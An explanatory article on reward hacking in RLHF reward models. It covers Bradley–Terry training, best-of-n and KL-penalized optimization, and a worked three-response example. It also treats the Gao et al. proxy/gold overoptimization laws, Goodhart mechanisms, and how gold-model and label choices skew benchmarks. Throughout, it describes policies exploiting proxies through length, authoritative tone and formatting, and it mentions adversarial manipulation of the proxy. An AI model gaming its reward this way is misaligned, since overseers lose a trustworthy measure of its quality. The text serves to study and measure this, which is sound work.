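# Synthetic benchmarks for reward hacking in reward models, and whether their results hold on real preference data

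## What does it mean for a reward model to be hacked, and why measure it synthetically?

A reward model is a neural network that takes in a prompt and a response and returns a single number estimating how much people would like the response. Developers use it in place of human judges when they train chatbots with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). A language model, called the policy, produces a response, the reward model scores it, and the training algorithm shifts the policy towards responses that score higher. Because the score is only an estimate, it can rise either because the responses are getting better or because they are drifting towards something the reward model overrates. The second case is called reward hacking.

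### From preference pairs to a proxy reward

Reward models are trained on comparisons between responses. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) gave hired labelers a Reddit post with two summaries and asked which was better. Their dataset holds 64,832 such comparisons. Each answer yields a preference pair, which consists of a prompt x, a preferred response y₊ and a rejected response y₋.

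Turning pairs into scores takes an assumption about how scores relate to choices. The usual one is the Bradley–Terry model, in which the probability that people prefer one response to another depends only on the gap between the two scores:

P(y₊ preferred to y₋) = σ(r(x, y₊) − r(x, y₋)), where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᵗ)

Equal scores mean a 50% chance either way, and a lead of 1 means about 73%. Training adjusts the reward model's parameters to make the observed choices as probable as possible, which amounts to minimizing the loss

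loss = −E[log σ(r(x, y₊) − r(x, y₋))]

where E is the average over the dataset. A pair in the right order with a wide margin adds almost nothing to the loss, while a pair in the wrong order adds a lot. Only differences enter the formula, so a constant added to every score changes nothing. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) draws a useful consequence from this: a reward model that is off by the same amount everywhere is numerically wrong and still harmless, since it ranks responses exactly as true quality does. Damage depends on whether the errors favor the responses that optimization will seek out.

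The reward model that a policy is optimized against is the proxy reward model, and its score is the proxy reward. There are two common ways to optimize. Best-of-n sampling leaves the policy as it is, draws n responses to a prompt and keeps the one with the highest proxy reward, so that a larger n means stronger optimization. Reinforcement learning changes the policy itself, usually with a penalty for moving too far from the starting point. In the version that Stiennon and colleagues used, the quantity to maximize is

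R(x, y) = r(x, y) − β log[π(y|x) / π₀(y|x)]

Here π is the policy in training, π₀ is the initial policy, and β controls how strongly moving away from π₀ is penalized. Averaged over the policy's own responses, the log-ratio is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures in nats how far π has moved from π₀. Stiennon and colleagues give two reasons for the penalty. It discourages the policy from collapsing onto a single kind of output, and it keeps the responses close to those the reward model was trained on. Best-of-n also has a KL divergence, which Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, compute from n alone as log n − (n − 1)/n, or 0.64 nats for 4 samples and 3.6 nats for 100.

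### What counts as hacking

The general worry predates language models. Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, holds that a statistical regularity tends to break down once someone relies on it for control. The popular wording is "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) illustrates it with exams. Marks are a fair measure of knowledge because students who know a subject tend to pass, but they become less reliable when the incentive to pass is strong enough that some students cheat.

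Reward hacking means raising proxy reward in ways that leave true quality unchanged or lower it. Overoptimization is a narrower term for the stage of optimization when proxy reward is still rising but true reward is falling. The features that language models exploit are often mundane. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) lists verbosity, agreement with the user, an authoritative tone and formatting among them.

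Formal definitions of reward hacking differ in strictness. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) calls a proxy and a true reward hackable if they rank some pair of policies in opposite orders, even if training would never lead from one policy to the other. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) requires that the proxy correlate with true reward on the behavior of some base policy, and counts optimization as hacking only when it ends with less true reward than that base policy had.

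### An example with three responses

Gans (2026), in *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms*, gives an example small enough to work by hand. He uses it for reinforcement learning with a KL penalty, but the same numbers serve for best-of-n. For a certain prompt the policy has only three possible responses:

| Response | Probability | True quality | Proxy reward |
|---|---|---|---|
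| A | 0.49 | 0.9 | 0.62 |
| B | 0.49 | 0.6 | 0.48 |
| C | 0.02 | 0.4 | 0.64 |

The proxy reward is 60% true quality and 40% a spurious feature that response C has in abundance. C is the worst response and has the highest score, but it appears only once in fifty samples.

Before any optimization, the proxy looks good. Its correlation with true quality is about 0.88 over the policy's own responses. In a random pair of different responses, the better one has the higher proxy reward 92% of the time, because nearly all such pairs consist of an A and a B.

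Now draw n responses and keep the one with the highest proxy reward. The order of the scores is C, then A, then B, which settles the outcome:

- C wins if it appears at all, with probability 1 − 0.98ⁿ.
- B wins only if every sample is B, with probability 0.49ⁿ.
- A wins otherwise, with probability 0.98ⁿ − 0.49ⁿ.

Weighting the three true qualities by these probabilities gives

expected quality = 0.4(1 − 0.98ⁿ) + 0.9(0.98ⁿ − 0.49ⁿ) + 0.6 × 0.49ⁿ = 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.98ⁿ − 0.3 × 0.49ⁿ

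The same steps for the proxy give 0.64 − 0.02 × 0.98ⁿ − 0.14 × 0.49ⁿ.

| n | Expected true quality | Expected proxy reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.743 | 0.552 |
| 2 | 0.808 | 0.587 |
| 4 | 0.844 | 0.613 |
| 19 | 0.741 | 0.626 |
| 100 | 0.466 | 0.637 |

With a few samples, quality rises mainly because A displaces B, and it peaks at n = 4. After that, there is hardly any B left to displace, and each further sample mostly adds another chance of drawing C. At n = 100, C wins 87% of the time. Between 4 and 100 samples, the proxy reward rises by 0.024 while true quality falls by 0.378, so someone watching only the proxy would see steady, slightly slowing progress.

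The definitions give different results for these numbers. Under Skalse and colleagues' criterion, the proxy is hackable from the start, since moving probability from A to C raises one reward and lowers the other. Overoptimization begins at n = 5. Laidlaw and colleagues would not call the result hacking until n = 19, when expected quality first falls below the original policy's 0.743. A claim that a method "prevents reward hacking" can therefore mean that quality never declines, or only that it never falls below its starting level.

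Reinforcement learning with a KL penalty produces the same rise and fall. The optimal policy multiplies each response's initial probability by exp(r/β), then rescales the results to sum to 1. Expected quality is 0.857 at β = 0.05 and drops to 0.555 at β = 0.005, where the penalty is much weaker. As β goes to zero, expected quality approaches 0.4, the quality of C, which is the limit Gans derives.

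An imperfect proxy does not always cause this rise and fall. Had C scored 0.60 instead of 0.64, best-of-n would have raised quality to 0.9 and kept it there. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) proves that, under mild conditions, true reward under best-of-n either moves in one direction throughout or reverses exactly once. Karwowski and colleagues ran some 30,400 trials in small artificial environments such as grid worlds, with randomly drawn pairs of true and proxy rewards, and found a drop in true reward in 19.3% of them. That figure depends on how they drew the rewards and is weak evidence about language models, but it suggests that the rise and fall is not inevitable.

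### Why people rarely trace the curve

In the example, true quality is listed in a table, but in practice somebody has to judge it. Stiennon and colleagues trained policies against an early version of their reward model, varying the strength of the KL penalty, and had human labelers compare the resulting summaries with reference summaries. Light optimization improved the summaries. Under heavier optimization, labelers preferred the summaries less often than the reward model predicted, and eventually its predictions became anti-correlated with their preferences. So the curve also appears with human judgments, at least for one reward model and one task.

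Gao and colleagues give three reasons why repeating that exercise at scale is difficult: it takes many labels to estimate a preference rate accurately, the effects of interest are small, and fitting a trend takes many measurements. When people are split about evenly, estimating the preference rate to a standard error of one percentage point takes around 2,500 comparisons. Measuring ten points along one curve would then take about 25,000 comparisons, and curves for six sizes of reward model would take about 150,000. That is more than twice the whole dataset of Stiennon and colleagues, whose training data alone took thousands of labeler hours. The labels also can't be reused in the next experiment, because a newly optimized policy writes new responses that nobody has judged.

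Human labels are also noisy. In the summarization project, where researchers trained the labelers and monitored them closely, labelers agreed with researchers on 77% of a sample of comparisons, and researchers agreed with one another on 73%. People often disagree about which of two summaries is better when their quality is nearly equal, and such pairs are common near the peak of the curve, where precision would be most useful.

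Some tasks avoid the problem because they have known answers that are easy to check. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) plots accuracy on GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems, against the number of samples in best-of-n, and accuracy under standard best-of-n shows the familiar rise and fall. But most chatbot requests have no known answer to check against, and reward models matter most for those requests.

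### Three stand-ins for human judgment

Researchers have turned to three kinds of substitute. The first is a gold reward model, a fixed model that stands in for human judgment. It labels the pairs used to train the proxy and later scores the optimized policy, as in the experiments of Gao and colleagues. The second is a preference dataset with a known bias, in which an irrelevant feature, most often length, correlates with the preferred response. Researchers can then measure how much a reward model has learned to reward the feature itself. The third is a set of matched pairs, each containing a good response and a version of it with one deliberate flaw. Researchers measure how often the reward model gives the good response the higher score.

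The gold model is usually much larger than the proxy. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) explains that this gap in size imitates the real situation, in which human preferences are too complex for a network of limited capacity to capture. Once the gold model is in place, labeling takes only computing time. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) describes an experiment with up to 300,000 comparisons, all labeled by a reward model with 70 billion parameters, for proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion.

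Biased datasets and matched pairs don't need a general-purpose judge, because the researcher knows in advance what the error would look like. The summarization project already included small tests of this kind. When labelers had improved a summary by making it shorter, the larger reward model scored the improved version higher only 62.6% of the time, while human evaluators preferred it 76.4% of the time, which exposed the model's bias towards longer summaries. *HARVE* (Liu, Bo and colleagues, 2026) contains 1,203 matched pairs, many on legal and compliance questions, with the flawed response kept to about the same length as the good one.

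### Two questions about transfer

A result from any of these stand-ins is of interest mainly for what it predicts elsewhere, and "does it transfer?" can mean two things.

Results on a fixed test set, meaning a set of responses collected in advance, transfer to training if a better score yields a better policy after optimization. Biased datasets and matched pairs can't show whether this happens, since scoring them involves no policy. In the three-response example, the original proxy orders 92% of random pairs correctly and leads to a quality of 0.466 at n = 100, while the variant in which C scores 0.60 orders 96% correctly and leads to 0.900. A gap of only four percentage points on the test set thus separates a proxy that performs badly under optimization from an ideal one. A less accurate proxy can also lead to a better result. One that ranks B first, A second and C last orders fewer than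 8% of pairs correctly, yet it ends at 0.600, well above the proxy with 92%. Test pairs drawn from the initial policy rarely include C, but best-of-n samples many responses and selects C if it appears and the proxy scores it highest. With real reward models, *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (2024) reports a positive but weak correlation between accuracy and the performance of the resulting policy.

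Transfer to human preferences means that a result obtained with a gold reward model still holds when people label the data and judge the final responses. Experiments with a gold model optimize a policy, so they can show the whole curve, but another neural network judges the final responses. That network may share blind spots with the proxy, so that responses exploiting both would score well and the experiment would underestimate hacking. It may also be easier for a proxy to imitate than human judgment is. A gold model can also be hacked. Laidlaw and colleagues used a large reward model as the true reward in their RLHF experiments, but they did not train a policy directly on it for comparison because they had found that enough optimization would hack that model too.

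## How does a benchmark with a proxy and a gold reward model work?

The usual design comes from experiments that Gao and colleagues ran at OpenAI in 2022. One gold model supplied both the labels and the final scores for a range of smaller proxy models, so the researchers could detect overoptimization without anyone reading the responses.

All of these models belong to the GPT-3 family from 2020, so the numbers below are out of date. Later researchers have used the same design with different models.

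### Labels from a gold model

Gao and colleagues took their setting from InstructGPT, the project in which OpenAI trained GPT-3 to follow instructions using human feedback. The prompts are varied instructions. The policy, which has 1.2 billion parameters in most runs, first learned to imitate human-written demonstrations. The gold model is a 6-billion-parameter reward model from InstructGPT.

To make the training data, the policy generates two responses to a prompt and the gold model scores both. The response with the higher score is always labeled as preferred. A lead of 0.01 produces the same label as a lead of 3, whereas human labelers would split almost evenly on the closer pair, as the Bradley–Terry model predicts. The team also tried drawing labels at random according to the gold model's confidence, but the results were noisier, so they returned to the deterministic rule. They generated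 100,000 comparisons, used 90,000 for training, and held out the other 10,000 to compute each proxy's validation loss (its loss on pairs it has not trained on).

The proxies range from 3 million to 3 billion parameters, or from one two-thousandth to half the size of the gold model. The team left out two even smaller proxies, which barely beat chance and did not follow the same trend as the others.

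A reward model's zero point is arbitrary, so plotting proxy and gold rewards together requires a common scale. The researchers shifted each model's scores so that the initial policy's average reward is 0, and rescaled the gold scores to a variance of 1. A gold reward of 0.5 is then half a standard deviation above the initial policy's average.

After the experiments were over, the team also corrected the scale of each proxy's scores. The proxies were trained on labels that record which response won but not by how much, so their predicted probabilities were poorly calibrated. The team multiplied each proxy's scores by a positive constant, chosen so that its predicted probabilities matched the gold model's as closely as possible on validation pairs. This doesn't change the ranking of responses, so best-of-n would have picked the same ones, and the team expected little or no effect on reinforcement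 learning.

### Optimizing the policy and measuring how far it moved

For best-of-n, the simplest procedure would be to run it again and again and average the gold rewards of the winners. That wastes most of the samples. OpenAI's *Measuring Goodhart's law*, a post on the mathematics of best-of-n, describes a cheaper estimator. Draw N responses once and rank them by proxy reward from 1 (worst) to N. Response number i is the best of a random subset of n exactly when the other n − 1 members come from the i − 1 responses below it, which happens with probability

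C(i − 1, n − 1) / C(N, n)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. Weighting the gold rewards by these probabilities gives the expected result of best-of-n for every n up to N from a single batch.

Averaging over many prompts is essential because results on single prompts are erratic. One prompt in the paper is the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" Out of 10 responses, a 12-million-parameter proxy scored "A sponge" highest, which had a gold score of 0.48. Out of 100, the top response was a sentence about a tornado full of debris, with a gold score of −0.34. Out of 30,000, it was an answer about a pothole, with a gold score of 0.55. The top response's proxy score rose each time, from 0.23 to 0.90 to 0.95.

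For reinforcement learning, the team used proximal policy optimization (PPO), an algorithm that limits how much the policy changes in each update. In all but one set of runs, they turned off the KL penalty and trained the policy only to maximize the proxy reward.

Reinforcement learning can run for any number of steps and best-of-n can use any number of samples, so the researchers measured how far each had gone by the KL divergence from the initial policy. For best-of-n, this is log n − (n − 1)/n. To derive the formula, each response is assigned a percentile u between 0 and 1 according to its proxy reward. The percentile of one random draw is uniformly distributed. The percentile of the best of n draws has density n·uⁿ⁻¹, which concentrates near 1 as n grows. The KL divergence is the average of log(n·uⁿ⁻¹) under that density, or log n + (n − 1) × (average of log u). The average of log u is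 −1/n, which gives the formula.

The argument depends on the n draws all being different. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy*, proved that in general the formula gives only an upper bound. In the three-response example from the previous section, the formula gives 3.6 nats at n = 100, but the true divergence is 3.1. The true divergence can never exceed log 50, or 3.9 nats, however large n gets, because the rarest response had an initial probability of one in fifty. Beirami and colleagues also showed that the formula is accurate when n² times the probability of the likeliest response is far below 1. At n = 60,000, this guarantee applies only if every response is much rarer than one in 3.6 billion. Paragraph-length responses should meet that condition easily, but a two-word answer like "A sponge" might not.

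With best-of-n sampling, KL divergence from the initial policy grows slowly as n increases. It is 5.9 nats at 1,000 samples and only 10 nats at 60,000. In OpenAI's summarization work, reinforcement learning typically reached about 10 nats before true quality began to fall.

### Two fitted laws and their peaks

The researchers plotted gold reward against the square root of the KL divergence, d = √KL. For small changes to a policy, the KL divergence grows with the square of the change, so d behaves like an ordinary distance.

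A bound from *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* gives another reason to use the square root. Suppose that gold rewards follow a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, and that the initial policy picks responses without regard to them. A policy K nats away from the initial one can then gain at most K/t + tσ²/2, for any positive t. This bound is tightest at t = √(2K)/σ, where it equals σ√(2K). Doubling the maximum gain therefore takes four times the divergence, and the maximum gain is a straight line when plotted against d.

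With R for gold reward, measured from the initial policy's level, Gao and colleagues found that two simple formulas fit their curves:

best-of-n: R(d) = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β log d)

The coefficients α and β depend on the method and the proxy. Roughly, α measures how much the gold reward rises per unit of distance, and β measures how quickly that gain shrinks as the distance grows.

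The best-of-n formula is a parabola. Its slope, α − 2βd, reaches zero at d = α/(2β). Putting that distance back into the formula gives a peak gold reward of α²/(4β), and the gold reward is back at its starting level at d = α/β, twice as far out. (A caption in the paper gives α/(2β) as the maximum gold score, but that is where the maximum lies, not how high it is.)

Take α = 1 and β = 0.25 as an illustration. These are round numbers, not fitted values.

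| Samples n | KL divergence (nats) | Distance d | Gold reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.64 | 0.80 | 0.64 |
| 10 | 1.40 | 1.18 | 0.83 |
| 147 | 4.00 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 2.43 | 0.95 |
| 60,000 | 10.00 | 3.16 | 0.66 |
| about 24 million | 16.00 | 4.00 | 0 |

The curve peaks at d = 2, which is 4 nats or about 147 samples. Ten samples already capture 83% of the available gain. The decline is slow at first, with a loss of only 0.05 between 147 and 1,000 samples, so an experimenter who stopped at 1,000 could easily mistake the curve for a plateau. It takes about 24 million samples to lose the entire gain.

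For reinforcement learning, the slope of the gold reward curve is α − β log d − β. The curve peaks where this is zero, at d = exp(α/β − 1), and the gold reward there is β times d. With α = 1 and β = 0.5, the peak is at d = 2.72, a KL divergence of 7.4 nats, with a gold reward of 1.36. The curve returns to its starting level at d = exp(α/β), which is always 2.72 times the peak distance, so the decline is more drawn out than for best-of-n.

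This second formula can't be right close to the starting point, because its slope there is infinite. The team tried alternatives without that defect, but replacing log d with log(1 + d) made extrapolation much worse, and a power law needed an extra coefficient whose best values brought it close to the logarithm. The formula describes the data well but has no theory behind it. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) later applied it to methods that train a policy directly on preference pairs, with no separate reward model. With win rates judged by GPT-4 in place of gold reward, the formula had half the error of a fitted quadratic function of the KL divergence.

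### What the 2022 experiments found

The best evidence for the best-of-n law is that it held on data Gao and colleagues collected after choosing the formula. They had data only up to n = 1,000 (about 6 nats) when they chose it, and then ran best-of-n up to n = 60,000 (about 10 nats). They did not test the reinforcement learning formula this way. They note in the 2023 conference version that they chose it after seeing the entire dataset, then fitted its coefficients to part of the data and checked it against the rest.

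They never found a satisfactory formula for the proxy reward. It grows roughly linearly with d, but a linear fit extrapolates badly. This matters to developers without a gold model, who see only the proxy curve.

With a policy of 1.2 billion parameters and a training set of 90,000 comparisons, both best-of-n coefficients changed smoothly, approximately with the logarithm of the proxy's size, and β fell as proxies grew. For reinforcement learning, a single value of α fitted every size, so the whole benefit of a bigger proxy came from changes in β. In the illustration above, lowering β only from 0.5 to 0.4 moves the peak from d = 2.72 to 4.48 and raises it from 1.36 to 1.79. Because the trends are smooth, the researchers could predict the peak gold reward for different proxy sizes.

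More comparisons gave higher gold rewards and less overoptimization, but α and β followed no clean trend. Below about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size learned almost nothing and did little better than random guessing, which gives a loss of log 2, or 0.693. More training on the same comparisons did not substitute for new ones. The average loss was 0.686 after one pass through 2,000 comparisons and 0.684 after four passes, but it fell to 0.655 after one pass through 8,000, which takes as many training steps as the four passes. Larger proxies did not need noticeably less data to get past the threshold. That contradicted other results inside OpenAI, and the team suspected a quirk of their setup.

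The researchers also guessed that two proxies with the same validation loss would withstand optimization equally well, regardless of their size and how much data they were trained on. They found only weak support for this. If it were true in general, a held-out test set would be enough to choose a reward model.

Four years later, *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* supplied the missing trend for data size. It varied the number of comparisons M from 600 to 300,000 and found that the peak gold reward grows in line with √(log M). This growth is slow, since √(log M) rises by only 40% over that 500-fold range. The same theory implies that the distance a policy can safely travel, in nats, should grow in proportion to log M. For the smallest proxies, with 0.6 billion parameters, plain log M fits about as well as √(log M) (an R² of 0.990 against 0.992), so the exact form of the growth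 is less certain than the fact that it is slow.

**Policy size.** Gao and colleagues compared a policy of 6 billion parameters with their usual one of 1.2 billion. The larger policy scored better before optimization and gained less from it. Gold reward peaked at nearly the same KL divergence for both, and the gap between proxy and gold reward was also nearly the same, so the larger policy did not appear to find the proxy's weaknesses sooner. Two sizes from one model family can't establish a trend, and this result is a poor guide to policies as capable as those of 2026.

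Reinforcement learning needed a far larger KL divergence than best-of-n, both to reach its peak gold reward and to decline from it. The researchers concluded that KL divergence should not be used to compare the amount of optimization across methods, because a policy can change in ways that increase the divergence without affecting either reward. The two methods look much more alike when gold reward is plotted against proxy reward, although reinforcement learning starts with a wider gap between the two rewards and reaches a higher peak gold reward.

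In a separate set of runs, the team added a KL penalty at various strengths. The gold reward still depended only on how far the policy had moved, so a penalized run that settled at a given distance did no better than an unpenalized run stopped there. In this respect, the penalty acted like early stopping. But it also raised the proxy reward at a given distance, which widened the gap between the proxy and gold rewards, so the team left it out of the main experiments.

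Gao and colleagues also said they were less confident in this finding than in the rest, because it was sensitive to training settings. A reader of their online post found it strange, because if the proxy reward differs at the same distance and the gold reward doesn't, the two kinds of run must be producing different policies that the gold model happens to score equally. The reply was a guess that penalized runs need many more steps to cover the same distance, and that something odd happens in the extra steps.

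More recently, Wang, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Rent-Seeking Language Models*, trained small policies with a light KL penalty and scored them with two gold models. Gold reward levelled off instead of falling, which they attribute to the penalty. However, between 41% and 66% of the final gain in proxy reward was not matched by a gain in gold reward.

**Repeated rounds.** Developers can also collect new labels as training proceeds and fit a new reward model each time. The reinforcement learning law gives an estimate of what this buys. Split a total distance d into k equal rounds, assume that α and β stay the same in each and that the distances add up, and the gold reward becomes

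R(d) = d(α − β log d + β log k)

Dividing a distance d into k rounds adds βd log k to the gold reward from a single round. In the example with α = 1 and β = 0.5, dividing the distance of 2.72 into four rounds would raise the gold reward from 1.36 to 3.24. Gao and colleagues did not run this experiment, and they expected the formula to fail for very short rounds.

### Why random error can't explain the fall

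A proxy with random errors will disappoint anyone who optimizes against it, since the responses with the highest scores are partly good and partly lucky. Let X be a response's gold reward and Z an independent error, so that the proxy reward is X + Z, and let both average zero. If both follow normal distributions, then

E[X | proxy reward = c] = c × Var(X) / (Var(X) + Var(Z))

The fraction is the slope of the regression line of X on X + Z. That slope is the covariance of X and X + Z divided by the variance of X + Z. The covariance equals Var(X) because X and Z are independent.

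With Var(X) = 1 and Var(Z) = 0.5, the fraction is two thirds. Responses with a proxy reward of 3 have an expected gold reward of 2, and those with a proxy reward of 6 have an expected gold reward of 4. The shortfall doubles from 1 to 2, but the expected gold reward still rises. The fraction is positive for any variances, so under these assumptions raising the proxy reward never lowers the expected gold reward. Since Gao and colleagues saw gold reward fall, at least one of the assumptions must be false.

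Errors could have heavier tails than the normal distribution, so that extreme values are much more common. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) proved that when independent errors have light tails, loosening the KL penalty raises true quality without limit, provided quality has no upper bound. With heavy-tailed errors, some policies reach an enormous proxy reward while being no better than the initial policy, because the easiest way to find an extreme score is to find an extreme error. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) similarly concludes that when errors follow a power law with a thicker tail than the goal, proxy and goal become negatively correlated among the top-scoring options.

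Heavy tails could therefore produce a rise followed by a fall, but real reward models show little sign of them. Kwa and colleagues examined the scores that two open reward models gave to random text, and the scores that one of them gave to 16,000 responses from a chat model. The scores on the chat responses looked approximately normal, and only one set of scores on random text was ambiguous.

Independent errors, whatever their distribution, can't make best-of-n lower the average gold reward below the initial policy's. If a response's gold reward were higher and its error the same, its proxy reward would be higher too, and best-of-n would be at least as likely to pick it. Selection therefore either favours better responses or doesn't depend on quality. The fitted parabola does fall below the initial policy's level once d passes α/β. If the law holds that far out, the errors must depend on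 the response and be highest for poor responses. Response C in the previous section fits this pattern, since it was the worst of the three and the only one that its proxy overrated.

### Four kinds of Goodhart's law

The random-error model is one of four mechanisms in a classification of Goodhart effects that *Embedded Agency* (2019) also describes. Gao and colleagues used this classification to interpret α and β.

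Regressional Goodhart is the mechanism just described, where selecting on an imperfect proxy also selects for noise. *Embedded Agency* gives the example of drafting basketball players on height alone. Height and ability are correlated, but the tallest candidates will usually be less able than their height suggests. Gao and colleagues link this mechanism to α. They interpret the difference in slope between proxy and gold reward, both roughly linear in d at first, as the share of optimization lost to noise.

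In extremal Goodhart, optimization pushes the policy into a region where the correlation seen in the training data no longer holds. Suppose longer answers were always better in that data. The proxy learns to reward length, and the policy then writes answers far longer than any in the data, at which point the extra length no longer helps. The team had seen optimized policies write very long answers where people would have preferred short ones. They expected this mechanism to be the main cause of the fall in gold reward, and so of β. If so, β is smaller for larger proxies because they score unfamiliar responses more accurately.

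Causal Goodhart occurs when a proxy rewards a feature that correlates with quality but doesn't cause it. For example, if informative answers tend to be long, a proxy may reward length, and a policy can then add words without adding information. In these experiments, this would look much like regressional Goodhart, so the curves can't be used to distinguish them.

Adversarial Goodhart requires a policy that actively manipulates the proxy. Gao and colleagues considered their models too weak to do this and warned that their scaling laws might break down for stronger models. This is a good reason not to extrapolate the 2022 coefficients to current systems.

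This mapping is debatable. A commenter on the Gao and colleagues post doubted that Goodhart effects separate neatly into two coefficients, and the reply conceded that only part of the regressional kind separates cleanly, with the rest "a bit blurry". The conference version of the paper keeps the interpretation of α but drops the discussion of the other three mechanisms. The argument for β was indirect, based on extremal effects being able to produce the fall when random noise can't. Nobody measured whether the losses came from unfamiliar responses.

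### What the gold model leaves out

The gold model's scores only approximate what people want. In the same online discussion, Gao and colleagues distinguished three gaps between an optimized policy and human intent. The policy's responses may differ from those the reward model trained on, the reward model may capture its training data imperfectly, and the data may misrepresent what people wanted. A gold-model experiment includes the first two gaps but not the third, because it treats the gold score as the truth. Gao and colleagues thought it plausible that most of the difficulty lies in the third gap. Their example is a robot hand that learned from human feedback to look as though it were grasping a ball. The riddle about holes is a simpler example. The gold model scored the pothole (0.55) above the sponge (0.48), so the experiment counts a switch from the expected answer to a stranger one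 as an improvement.

Gao and colleagues also warned that their results might not carry over to real training because reward models are substantially correlated with one another, and their own proxies and gold model share an architecture. In the conference version, they add that the method can give only a lower bound on overoptimization, and that the underestimate probably gets worse as the proxy approaches the size of the gold model. A proxy as large as the gold model and trained on unlimited labels from it could become a near-perfect copy. The measured overoptimization would then vanish, even though every disagreement between the gold model and people remained. Some of the improvement from 3 million to 3 billion parameters may come from larger proxies being better at imitating this particular gold model.

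Finally, the authors were concerned that nearly all their results came from a single setting, though they had seen similar curves in WebGPT, a project on answering questions using a web browser. Later evidence eases this concern. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) trained policies on rewards from written grading criteria instead of a learned preference score. On medical questions, the gold score peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while the proxy score kept rising to 72%.

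## Which construction choices change the result?

Gold reward has risen and then fallen in experiments with several gold models and tasks, so there is little doubt that the effect exists. The height of the peak, the size of the fall and the apparent benefit of a remedy are less certain, because they depend on choices researchers make before optimization starts.

### The gold model

The gold model is usually far larger than the proxy. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) paired a gold model of 7 billion parameters with proxies of 70 million.

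The size of the proxy reward model relative to the gold model affects the result, but nobody can say which ratio is realistic, because the gold model stands in for people, who have no parameter count. Gao and colleagues found less overoptimization with larger proxies. When Wolf and colleagues switched to proxies with 160 million parameters, their policies reached higher gold rewards. A benchmark with tiny proxies therefore probably shows more hacking than a developer with a large reward model would see.

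The gold model's training data determines what counts as quality. The 7-billion-parameter model comes from AlpacaFarm, a framework for simulating human feedback, and was trained on human preferences. In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) trained theirs on Reddit votes for short stories. It agreed with 79% of held-out votes, but they caution that this doesn't show that it reliably judges stories written by an optimized policy.

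A base model shared by gold and proxy probably makes hacking look milder than it is. Let V be a response's true quality, S an error that both models make, such as overrating confident prose, and Z an error that only the proxy makes. The gold reward is V + S and the proxy reward is V + S + Z. Let all three be independent and normal with mean zero, and give V a variance of 1 and the two errors a variance of 0.5 each. By the regression formula from the previous section, responses with a proxy reward of 4 have

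expected gold reward = 4 × 1.5/2 = 3

expected true quality = 4 × 1/2 = 2

The benchmark would report a shortfall of 1 when the real shortfall is 2, missing half of the hacking because the judge makes the same mistake.

The evidence that reward models share errors comes from work on ensembles, which combine several reward models in the hope that their mistakes cancel. *Helping or Herding?* (2023) compares ensembles whose members differ in random seed from pretraining onwards with ensembles whose members differ only in fine-tuning seed. Policies could still hack an ensemble when all its members had similar error patterns. The paper also warns that using a proxy and a judge whose base models share pretraining data may understate reward hacking. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) takes two points from that paper and *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*: ensembles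 help most when their members differ before reward-model training begins, and judges with related data and architectures can share the errors that optimization finds.

That is indirect evidence about gold models. A direct test would swap the judge while keeping the proxies and policies fixed. Raychev and colleagues used a gold model, proxies and policies that all belong to the Qwen3 family. They made a limited attempt at such a test with a different judge, but the result was inconclusive.

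Many experiments also use the same gold model. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* and Wolf and colleagues all use the AlpacaFarm model for their gold scores. Agreement among the three is weaker evidence than it appears, because any quirk of that model would affect them all.

### The labels

Gao and colleagues always labeled the response with the higher gold score as preferred, which imitates a labeler who is never wrong or unsure. To imitate disagreement between labelers, researchers either sample each label from the gold model's predicted probability or flip a fixed share of the labels at random.

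Random flips have a property that human errors lack. If a labeler would choose y₊ with probability p, and a share ε of labels is flipped, the recorded label favors y₊ with probability

p′ = ε + (1 − 2ε)p

When each label is flipped with probability ε = 0.25, a response that was always preferred (p = 1) is labeled as preferred 75% of the time, and an even choice stays at 50%. No pair crosses 50%, so with unlimited data the proxy would still rank every pair correctly. But a slight preference moves the label probability only half as far from 50% as it would without flips, so detecting it takes about four times as many labels.

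Label noise does have an effect when data is limited, however. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* reports results for proxies trained on 10,000 to 80,000 pairs, with either no labels flipped or 25% flipped, the rate used in earlier ensemble experiments. Hacking was more pronounced with flipped labels and more apparent with fewer pairs. In some runs, gold reward fell from the start. In others, it stayed flat or fell at low and medium sample counts and then rose, which the researchers call "reward grokking" and don't explain. They trained only four proxies per setting, so it is hard to tell whether these patterns occur regularly.

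Suppose that the errors are systematic, and that in a quarter of the pairs labelers choose the worse response because it has a more authoritative tone. The labels are still 75% correct, as with random flips, but more data no longer helps. The proxy learns to reward the tone, so it ends up wrong about those pairs, and a policy can add that tone to any response. Wang and colleagues name authoritative tone and formatting as cues that consistently won approval from human labelers, and they note that AI labelers pass on blind spots of their own. A benchmark with 25% random flips therefore matches the rate of human error but omits the systematic errors that optimization can exploit.

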